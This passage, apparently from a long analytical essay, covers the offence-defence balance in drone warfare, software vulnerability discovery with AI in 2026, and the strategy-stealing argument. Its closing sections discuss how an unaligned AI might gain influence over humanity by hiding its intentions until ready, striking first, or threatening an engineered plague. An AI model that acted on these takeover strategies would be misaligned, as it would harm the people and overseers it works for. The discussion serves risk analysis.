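The balance also depends on whether the attacker wants to take land or do damage. In the war in Ukraine, neither side can take much land, but each can hit the other's power stations, refineries and factories. Plichta (2025), in *Precise mass in action*, found that Ukraine's long-range attack drones did severe harm to Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, even though air defences could shoot them down. Ukraine has a similar problem with Russian ballistic missiles. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) calculates that if Russia fired 840 in a year and Ukraine intercepted 10.2 percent, 754 would get through.

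People disagree about whether the changes in Ukraine amount to a revolution in warfare. *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Biddle, 2023) calls them evolutionary. According to a summary by SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University, Biddle argues that both sides had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment, so the results were more like those of the world wars than one would expect from the equipment.

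*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that cheap, precise drones undermine the old principle of concentrating one's forces, and predicts that drone production will accelerate. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) also argues that the war in Ukraine is changing military doctrine. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* (Fried, 2025) describes a tactical revolution but questions whether it will prove decisive, because defences against drones are improving quickly.

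Biddle wrote before drones caused most of the casualties in Ukraine. Advance rates since then still fit his view quite well, and sending soldiers forward in ones and twos is an extreme version of the dispersal he describes. But if armies can survive only by giving up massed attacks, drones have changed what skilled troops can achieve. That is a shift towards defence on land, though it may not last. ISW expects Ukraine's current methods to work only until Russia adapts.

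### Six centuries of war deaths

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, made a much more general claim in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023). His chart of conflict deaths since 1400, as a share of world population, shows no obvious long-run trend even though weapons improved enormously. He similarly argued that attackers in software and biology have far better tools than they did a few decades ago but have not overwhelmed defenders. The balance may be stable partly because whoever invents a weapon soon has to defend against copies of it.

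Cullen O'Keefe, who works on the law and governance of AI, replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* (2024). He agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had objected that the chart's logarithmic scale makes the death rate look steadier than it is. On such a scale, a rise from 2 to 20 deaths per 100,000 people looks the same as a rise from 20 to 200, but in a world of two billion people the first is 360,000 extra deaths and the second is 3.6 million.

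O'Keefe's main objection is that death rates don't measure the balance, which is specific to each pair of opponents. Even if the balance shifted in the same direction for every pair, the effect on deaths would be unclear. If attacking became easier, wars might become more frequent but shorter. If the number of wars doubled and each killed half as many people, the death rate would stay the same.

Deaths can be a misleading measure of the offence-defence balance. Fearon compared Europe before the French Revolution with Europe after Napoleon. By his measure, attack was easier in the later period, yet the great powers' battle deaths fell from about 34,000 a year to about 7,000.

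O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead of deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is 99 percent confident that the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago controlled much less than 1 percent. Territory is better evidence about conquest, but its concentration in a few states reflects better administration and transport as well as easier attack.

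He also notes that the worst wars seem to have become deadlier. On the chart, conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 appear only after 1600. One reader replied that wars had simply grown larger. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4 or 5 percent of Britain's population but hardly affected the world total, because it involved only a small part of the world. The chart also omits the Mongol conquests of the thirteenth century, which by some estimates killed a larger share of humanity than either world war.

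An average over centuries can also hide the events that matter most for dominance. A society that loses everything during a brief period of easy conquest gains nothing if defence recovers later. O'Keefe adds that an AI might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. In his example, an AI that made the air unbreathable would threaten humans but not machines that could maintain themselves. The copying that Tabarrok's argument relies on would then give humans little protection.

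The long series is evidence against the idea that every major advance in weapons makes the world permanently more violent, but it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. No nuclear war has occurred in the 81 years since 1945. Even with a constant annual risk of 3.6 percent, there would have been a 5 percent chance of getting through those years without one.

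## Whether defence gains when both sides grow stronger, with software as the test

AI can give both attackers and defenders more of what they already have, such as drones or searches for mistakes in software, though people who ask which side AI will help often have a new kind of weapon in mind. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when both sides double their efforts, the two increases often don't cancel out. In their models, growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

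In a shorter version for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use the dreadnought to explain the difference between new weapons and more weapons. The first dreadnought was a new kind of ship, but the race between Britain and Germany was mostly about building more of them. They think growth in numbers has more predictable effects, because a new kind of weapon usually needs new tactics, which armies work out partly by trial and error in war.

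Software is the best available test because AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find, and several organisations count both the flaws found and those attackers exploit.

### Two measures of the balance

A contest success function is a formula that gives the expected result of an attack from what the attacker and the defender each invest. If *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's and *S* the attacker's success, then

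expected *S* = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Success can be measured as a win or loss, or as an amount, such as the territory an army takes. The formula that Bressler and colleagues use for the attacker's chance of winning, *mA* ÷ (*mA* + *D*), is a contest success function. Its result stays the same if both sides double their investment, so it cannot show any effect of growth. Lynn-Jones's definition of the balance has the same limitation. It implies that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million just overcomes $2 million.

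Garfinkel and Dafoe propose two measures that can change as investment grows.

- **Ratio-for-success** fixes the result the attacker wants and asks what ratio of investments achieves it. It is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect that result. A higher number means that attack is easier.
- **Success-from-a-ratio** fixes the ratio of investments and asks how well the attacker can expect to do. With equal investments, for example, it is *F*(*D*, *D*).

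A border wall shows why the level of investment can matter. If the defender can afford only half the wall, the attacker goes around it. A defender with twice the money can close the gap, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much. That is hard to check, since France also lost because it had sent its best reserves to the wrong place.

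### Searching for flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the idea to zero days, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. An attacker gains a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. The defender here is everyone who wants the flaw fixed, including the software company, its customers and independent researchers.

In their simple model, a piece of software has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to find and the defender to miss is

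expected unpatched finds = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) ÷ *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows the results for ten flaws.

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected unpatched finds | Attacker's effort needed for one unpatched find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
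| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 | No amount is enough |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found more than half the flaws, more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer. The other measure, the defender's effort divided by the effort the attacker needs for one unpatched find, also rises and then falls. It is 1.6 when the defender's effort is 2, 2.5 at an effort of 5, and 1.6 at 8.

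Large programs have far more than ten flaws. If a program has 1,000 and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect 9.9 of its ten to be unpatched. If the defender doubles its effort and finds twenty, that number falls only to 9.8. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders achieve little by searching for flaws, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, he is right when defenders find only a small share of the flaws, but not when they can find most of them.

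In this model, a stronger attacker has no advantage once the defender has found and fixed every flaw. Even a very rich attacker would find only the same ten flaws and could use none of them. A small country would not have to pay for all the searching itself, because it uses much of the same software as large countries and benefits when anyone fixes it. The attacker's resources still matter if some flaws remain unfixed. Against a defender who has found five of the ten flaws, an attacker who doubles its effort from 5 to 10 also doubles its unpatched finds, from 2.5 to 5.

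### Why it helps the defender if both sides find the same flaws

Human researchers look for flaws in different ways, so it may be reasonable to treat their searches as independent. AI tools may be more alike. Suppose each side finds five of the ten flaws. If the searches are independent, the defender will on average have found half of the attacker's five, which leaves the attacker with 2.5. If similar tools lead the defender to four of the attacker's five, the attacker has one left. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the attacker has none left.

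Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. More searching may help the attacker at first, but more overlap between the two sides' searches would help the defender.

The overlap only helps if the defender fixes the flaw before the attacker uses it. When both sides are likely to find the same flaw in the same month, speed matters more. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's wait between reporting a flaw to a developer and making it public. The wait falls from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The shorter wait makes sense if somebody else will probably find the flaw soon, but it gives developers much less time to fix it.

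### Soldiers along a front

The same pattern appears in a model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of *N* points along a front. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces at a few points, but only so many soldiers can usefully fight in one place. To break through at a point, the attacker needs several times the defender's force there.

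Suppose there are ten points, and neither side can use more than one unit of force at any of them. The force that gets through at a point is the attacking force there minus twice the defending force, so the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at that point to get through.

| Force on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Force that gets through at each attacked point | Total that gets through |
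|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With five units, the defender has half a unit everywhere, and the attacker can never bring more than one unit to any point. Even an attacker with 100 units would not get through. The model has only one round and no reinforcements, whereas a real army of that size could attack the same place again the next day. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that more realistic assumptions don't change the basic pattern. A model that Biddle and others built in 1991, with several dozen parameters, also predicts it.

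The model also fits the First World War quite well, since attackers did much better on the thinly held Eastern Front than on the crowded Western one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate their model with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies misled the German army about where they would land, so it had to spread its forces among several stretches of coast. The Allies could then outnumber the defenders on the beaches they had chosen. They were also close to the limit of how many troops they could use, and Sword Beach became congested. If both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans might have been able to defend every likely landing place. If both had had much smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough men to achieve anything. The example doesn't test the model, because we can't observe how the invasion would have gone with different armies.

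### The four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat both cases as examples of a more general model in which an attack can succeed at many separate places. Four conditions together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling.

| Condition | In software | On a front |
|---|---|---|
| **Local defence superiority:** the attacker gains almost nothing at a place that the defender covers fully | A flaw that the defender also finds is not a zero day | The attacker cannot reach two to one against a full unit |
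| **Defensive saturation:** with enough investment, the defender covers every place fully | The number of flaws is finite | The number of points and the room at each are limited |
| **Gap exploitation:** at some lower level of investment, the attacker will probably find a badly covered place | The two sides find different flaws | The attacker concentrates and the defender spreads out |
| **Aggregative success:** success at one place gives the attacker something worth having, and failure everywhere gives it nothing | One unpatched flaw is useful | One breakthrough is useful |

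An attacker that invests nothing has no success. As both sides invest more, the attacker finds gaps and its success rises. When the defender covers everything, the attacker's success falls back to about zero. The four conditions are sufficient for this pattern but not necessary.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship, which fires *D* interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability *P*, and each missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability *Q*. If *D* is a multiple of *A*, the expected number of hits is

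*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D* ÷ *A*)

If *P* is 80 percent and *Q* is 50 percent, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and 100 against 100 produce ten. Growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. To reverse this, the ship would need enough interceptors to form something like a solid wall, and they would get in one another's way long before that. The defender can still do better by buying more interceptors than the attacker has missiles. With 20 interceptors against ten missiles, expected hits fall to 0.2.

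Defence against swarms of drones may be different, because defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

### What the software model leaves out

In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, someone must first write a fix, and everyone who uses the software must install it. To account for this, let *f* be the share of the defender's discoveries that it fixes in time. The attacker can then use *A* × (*N* − *fD*) ÷ *N* flaws, as long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*.

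| Share of discoveries fixed in time | Effort 2 | Effort 5 | Effort 8 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 9.0 |

If defenders fix half or fewer of the vulnerabilities they find, growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker, so offensive-then-defensive scaling never reaches its defensive phase, however good the search tools become.

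The model also leaves out new flaws, but programmers change most software constantly. Suppose they introduce 100 flaws a month, and defenders find and fix 10 percent of all existing flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 1,000, because 10 percent of 1,000 is 100. If better tools raise the monthly share to 50 percent, the number settles at 200. If AI also triples the amount of new code and new flaws, the number settles at 600. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this point and expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

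Finally, the model has a single defender. In reality, thousands of companies and volunteer projects write software, and millions of organisations use it, some of which install a fix within hours while others take months.

### The flaws of 2026

The best-known catalogue of software flaws is the list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVEs. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. The site CVE.ICU counted slightly fewer, 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI.

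The number of flaws that attackers use has also risen, but more slowly by most counts. Three organisations have published comparisons. VulnCheck's are in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026). *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports those of Talos, the research unit of the network company Cisco. Google Threat Intelligence Group's are in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as summarised in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026).

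| Source | Periods compared | Newly disclosed flaws | Flaws that attackers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 and the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | Autumn 2026 and a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January–August 2026 and the 2025 average | More than doubled during 2026 | Up 71%, from 10.5 to 18 a month |
| Google, zero days only | January–August 2026 and the 2025 average | – | Up 38%, from 8 to 11 a month |

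The sources count different things. VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, or more than 80 a month, which is several times Google's figure. In VulnCheck's and Talos's data, the number of exploited flaws has grown much more slowly than the number disclosed. But Woollacott reports that Google's researchers see the two numbers following similar trends, although zero-days rose less.

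The count of zero days is the closest to what the model predicts. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero day as a flaw exploited before a fix was publicly available. If both sides had doubled a small effort, the model would predict nearly twice as many zero days, but the count rose by 38 percent. Perhaps defenders increased their searching more than attackers did. Attackers may also have found flaws they have not used yet, or have used undetected.

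The number of zero days also varies for other reasons. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, gives Google's totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Eleven a month would make about 132 for 2026, the highest of the four years, though not by a huge margin.

VulnCheck's figures also show that attackers are exploiting a smaller proportion of disclosed flaws. Garrity finds that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published ones fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, or 1.3 percent, so AI-discovered flaws don't seem unusually dangerous.

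This evidence is weaker than it looks. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after it becomes public, so many flaws from 2026 have not had time to enter the count. Garrity partly corrects for this by counting only flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 of these in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. But the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days to 80.

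According to KIberblick, the share was still about 1.4 percent in November. If the share stays constant, the number of flaws attackers use grows as fast as the total, which is rising quickly. If 1.4 percent applied to all 100,222 flaws, attackers would have used about 1,400 of them, nearly three times as many as in the first half of the year. But the November figure may just repeat the July one, so it is too early to say whether this has happened.

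Attackers use AI, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence of this in real attacks. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with the help of AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that.

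The Talos researchers expect the surge in newly found flaws to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. They share the model's assumption that the number of flaws is finite, which can be tested fairly clearly. If they are right, the number of newly found flaws should eventually fall even as the tools keep improving, though it was still rising in October 2026.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

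Microsoft has kept up with the surge in flaws better than most. Hinton reports that its monthly security release covered 975 flaws in September 2026 and 1,415 in October, up from an average of about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already used three of the September flaws and one of the October ones. A rich company with full control of its own code can evidently fix flaws much faster when it has to, but its customers still have to install the fixes.

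Open-source software, which anyone can use and change, often depends on a few volunteers. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. The table combines its dashboard and ledger figures for 2 November, as given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

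| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Anthropic's models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that they confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws in the ledger marked as disclosed to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws in the ledger marked as fixed | 217 |

The number of flaws marked as fixed was only about 4 percent of the number marked as disclosed. The gap had grown since early September, when the ledger listed 2,096 flaws reported to maintainers and 202 fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Over the next two months, Anthropic reported well over 2,000 more flaws, but the number of fixes rose by 15.

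VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concludes that the project gives maintainers more work than they can handle. Some of that work is wasted. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. The ledger also lists 1,654 findings as duplicates, nearly eight times the number listed as fixed. If many of these are flaws that somebody else had already reported, rather than flaws that Anthropic reported twice, they would be a sign of the overlap that helps defenders in the model.

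Some of VulnCheck's criticism goes too far. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which checked the criticism against Anthropic's data, notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. The count of fixes also seems out of date. By the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) was reporting 629 confirmed fixes for the same 5,087 flaws, spread across 680 projects.

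That is about 12 percent, far below the half that defenders need in the model before growth on both sides starts to help them. But many of the reports were only weeks old, and the share will rise as maintainers work through them. By comparison, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those flaws are of a different kind, but the company did not need anyone else to act on its reports.

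### AI agents attacking and defending the same machines

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) compared attack and defence more directly in *Cybersecurity AI*, running 23 matches on a training platform for security specialists. In each 15-minute match, two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4, received identical computers with security flaws. One agent on each team tried to break into the other team's computer, while another tried to fix the flaws in its own team's computer. With two teams in each match, the experiment produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

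| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: fixing at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: fixing a flaw and keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: also keeping the other team out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks almost twice as successful as attack if fixing one flaw counts as success, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.02). The difference disappears under the stricter definitions, mostly because defending agents often broke something by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Balassone and colleagues conclude that attack and defence are close to parity.

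The experiment is too small to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the data are compatible with anything from attack doing 30 percentage points better than defence to attack doing 4 points worse. The strict definitions are also hard on the defender. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers, but a computer that stayed safe and kept running still counts as a failed defence if the agent didn't fix a flaw.

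Other features of the setup may have helped the defenders. They had full access to their own computers from the start, and 15 minutes was often too short for an attacker to finish. Some of the agents needed human guidance. Two of the seven researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The exact rates are therefore mainly of historical interest, though the finding that careless repairs do a lot of damage may hold for longer.

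### Defence as an organisational problem

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar point in September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an article for the news site The Record, that Chismon cited the computer security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones.

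An attacker can easily tell whether an attack has worked, so an AI system can keep trying until one does, whereas a defender often can't tell whether a change has made a system safer. Defenders also have to change systems while people are using them, and a bad fix can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack. Somebody therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon concludes that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects attacks to grow as a result.

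This is a good argument about speed, but it applies less to searching for flaws. A software company can let AI search a copy of its code without risk to its customers, and can test a fix before releasing it. The problem Chismon describes arises when an organisation has to change its own live systems.

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) criticise arguments based on scaling, including Garfinkel and Dafoe's, for assuming that defenders respond to danger by investing more. The largest technology companies do this, but many other organisations rely on old software, have few security staff and install updates late. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication.

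Murphy and Stone think that many of these organisations have been safe because nobody bothered to attack them. Suppose an attacker would gain $2,000 on average from attacking a small firm, but the attack requires $10,000 worth of skilled work. The firm is safe even if its security is terrible. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack pays, although nothing about the firm has changed. This corresponds to the case in the software model where only the attacker's effort grows. With ten flaws and a defender's effort of 2, raising the attacker's effort from 2 to 8 increases the number of unpatched flaws the attacker finds from 1.6 to 6.4.

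They predicted that attacks would soon increase dramatically, but this had not happened by September 2026. Martin notes that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is only moderate evidence against the more alarming forecasts, because the most capable models were new, their developers restricted access to some of them, and small firms may not notice or report attacks.

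The most costly failures that Murphy and Stone describe happened after a fix was available. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, about two months after Microsoft had released an update that would have stopped it. That year, the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and fixed most of its systems within days, but missed an old one. Chinese state hackers got in through that system in May and stayed until the end of July.

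An audit warned Equifax that it didn't keep track of its software properly. Years later, hackers took records on about 148 million Americans. The United States had the strongest software industry in the world at the time, and the maintainers of the faulty program had already published a fix.

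## Whether whoever holds most resources can keep its share

Equifax could have protected itself by installing the update everywhere, as more careful companies did. A well-known argument about advanced AI assumes that people will be much better at this kind of copying. It holds that if most of the world's resources belong to people whose AI systems do what they want, those people can keep most of the influence over the future, because they can also use any method a rival uses to gain influence. That last premise is called the strategy-stealing assumption.

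Other writers doubt that shares would stay constant if everyone used equally good methods. They think growth could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, unless rivals stop the leader first.

### From board games to coalitions

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. The argument shows only that what one side can do, the other can do too, and doesn't involve copying moves as they happen.

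Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* extends the idea to many players who act at the same time and divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition against the last one and know its strategy, including the odds of any random choices. If each of the 99 independently uses the same strategy, all 100 players can expect the same share, so the coalition can expect 99 percent of the total.

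More generally, for any whole number *k* greater than 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1) ÷ *k* of the players can expect at least that fraction of the total. To do this, it divides into *k* − 1 groups the size of its opponent, and each group copies the opponent. Any players left over don't add to the guaranteed fraction, so the guarantee is weaker for small majorities.

| Coalition's share of the players | Share of the total it can be sure to expect |
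|---|---|
| 99% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |

A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that nobody can improve on these guarantees. Suppose five players have $2 each and secretly choose red or blue. Each player in the larger group then pays $1 to each player in the smaller group. Two players who agree to choose different colours will always finish with at least $5 of the $10, so the other three, who started with 60 percent of the money, can never finish with more than half.

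In other games, a majority can take nearly everything. If the prize goes to whoever picks the most popular item on a long list, a majority can secretly agree on an item that outsiders will rarely guess. A minority therefore has no strategy that protects it in every game.

### The argument about AI

Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, applied this reasoning to the real world in 2019. In his example, people control 99 percent of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI, one whose goals people don't share, controls the other 1 percent. The argument has five premises.

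1. What happens in the long run depends mainly on who has how much influence.
2. A good plan for almost any long-term goal can be turned into a plan for gaining influence that would serve other goals too.
3. People have AI that is as capable as the unaligned AI and works for them.
4. Groups that have equal resources and use the same strategy can expect equal results.
5. People can act as 99 groups, each as effective as the unaligned AI.

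If all five hold, people can expect to keep 99 percent of the influence.

Christiano calls the influence in the second premise "flexible", because its holders can decide later what to do with it. People need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the very long run. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips already knows its long-run goal, but it would still begin by acquiring money and other resources. People's AI can acquire resources in the same way on their behalf.

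The conclusion is about averages. If people had a 99 percent chance of ending up with everything and a 1 percent chance of ending up with nothing, their expected share would also be 99 percent.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He doesn't think it is strictly true, but he considers it close enough to be a useful starting point. Some readers of the list concluded that the assumption is mostly false.

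### AI that doesn't work for the majority

Christiano worries most that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning how to make it serve them. If every such AI ended up with the goal of making paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for somebody who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everybody else. The 99 percent would then own most of the computers but could not safely use them to compete.

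Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, objects that even obedient AI might not be enough for its users to keep their share of resources. Suppose a person plays chess against a superhuman program and has an equally strong program as an assistant. The person may know that the opponent is getting better positions but not understand why. They will lose if the assistant follows their ideas about which positions are worth having, so to compete they have to let it choose the moves. In the same way, an AI that defers to its users' judgement about which resources to acquire may lose to one that plans for itself.

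Christiano replies that the AI can find a strategy by the same methods its rival used, without having to watch and imitate the rival. Users who expect the rival's resources to be more valuable than their own would also want their AI to acquire the same kind, even if they couldn't say why. This answers part of the objection, but the third premise then requires AI that people can trust on questions they cannot check and with plans they don't understand, which is much harder to achieve than AI that follows instructions.

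### Threats and first strikes

The fourth premise fails if one side can do damage that the other cannot do in return. People are vulnerable to disease, so an unaligned AI could threaten them with an engineered plague, a threat they could not make against software. But people might be able to cut off the AI's electricity or destroy the factories that make its chips, and Christiano accepts that machines could turn out to be more fragile than people.

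A threat can work without anyone carrying it out. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1 percent of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The agents who hold the other 99 percent cannot copy this strategy, because they want the world to survive. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is.

A commenter on his argument compares the contest to a duel between two equally fast gunmen. One plans to copy whatever the other does, but the other shoots first, leaving him no chance to copy. This is technically consistent with the assumption, which requires only that an equally good strategy was available at the start, because the copier could also have shot first. But he would have needed to know that he was in a duel. An AI with 1 percent of the world's resources might hide its intentions until it was ready, while the people with the other 99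 percent could not easily hide theirs and might not even know that they had an opponent.

How much this matters depends on the offence-defence balance. If a small actor cannot destroy much, the majority has time to notice the threat and use its greater resources. The majority can also stop the minority instead of copying it, which is why Christiano thinks a large human coalition could often do better than the argument suggests.

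### Values that make a side less competitive

People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If they invest a tenth of their resources in it and the AI invests everything, the contest is between 9.9 units and 1, and the AI's share rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. Christiano expects this to happen only once, because the people who do care about the distant future would go on investing as much as the AI. He adds that a majority could tax those who save. If people as a whole kept investing less, however, the AI would keep gaining. With resources that grow two percentage points a year faster, it would draw level after

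ln 99 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 230 years

In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if everyone could build AI that served them. He distinguishes this problem from the waste that competition often causes. In an ordinary arms race, for example, both sides would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, so an agreement could help them both.

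No agreement would help against what he calls "locust-like" values. An actor with these values wants only to expand and consume as fast as possible. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even an AI that wanted paperclips would object to this because it would lose material for making them, but the locust-like actor loses nothing it cares about.

Carlsmith also gives more ordinary examples. People with good values may refuse to lie or steal, may have to protect frail human bodies, and may stop to think while others act. He also doubts that a century of success for liberal states is enough evidence that the most competitive political systems are decent.

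He admits that he can choose whichever rival has an advantage over good values, and perhaps nobody will ever build a locust. One commenter on the talk sees about an 80 percent chance that defence will have the advantage in space, which would let people hold what they had already settled. On that view, unchecked locusts would reduce the value of the future by about 20 percent. The everyday disadvantages seem more worrying than the locusts, because people already spend most of what they earn on the present and accept moral limits on how they compete.

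Carlsmith's remedy is to stop the most dangerous competitors from arising or growing too strong. That might mean limiting space colonisation or military power, and somebody would have to enforce the limits. He thinks the best futures probably need a good deal of this, but he is frightened by how easily it could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

### A majority that doesn't act together

Taylor's proof doesn't require the 99 groups to cooperate with one another, but each has to be as well coordinated as the AI it is copying, which is still a demanding condition. The Netherlands, for example, has roughly 1 percent of the world's economy, and its government, companies and voters often want different things.

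Christiano suggests that AI systems may find it easier than people do to combine, because their goals may be easier to state precisely. Two of them could agree on an exact compromise and then act as one. People who don't yet know what they want have to set up an institution to control their joint resources and then argue about how to run it. He thinks people are good enough at this that it won't be a big problem. The conquest of Mexico gives some reason to doubt that, since the Spaniards won largely by turning one part of a much larger population against another.

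### A lead that widens by itself

The strategy-stealing argument implies that shares stay the same when everyone's resources grow at the same rate. If two actors with 60 and 40 units both double their resources, they have 120 and 80, and the larger one still has 60 percent. But its share rises if larger actors grow faster.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, examines what happens when an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. If *Y*₀ is its output at the start and *k* is a constant, its output after *t* years is

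*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

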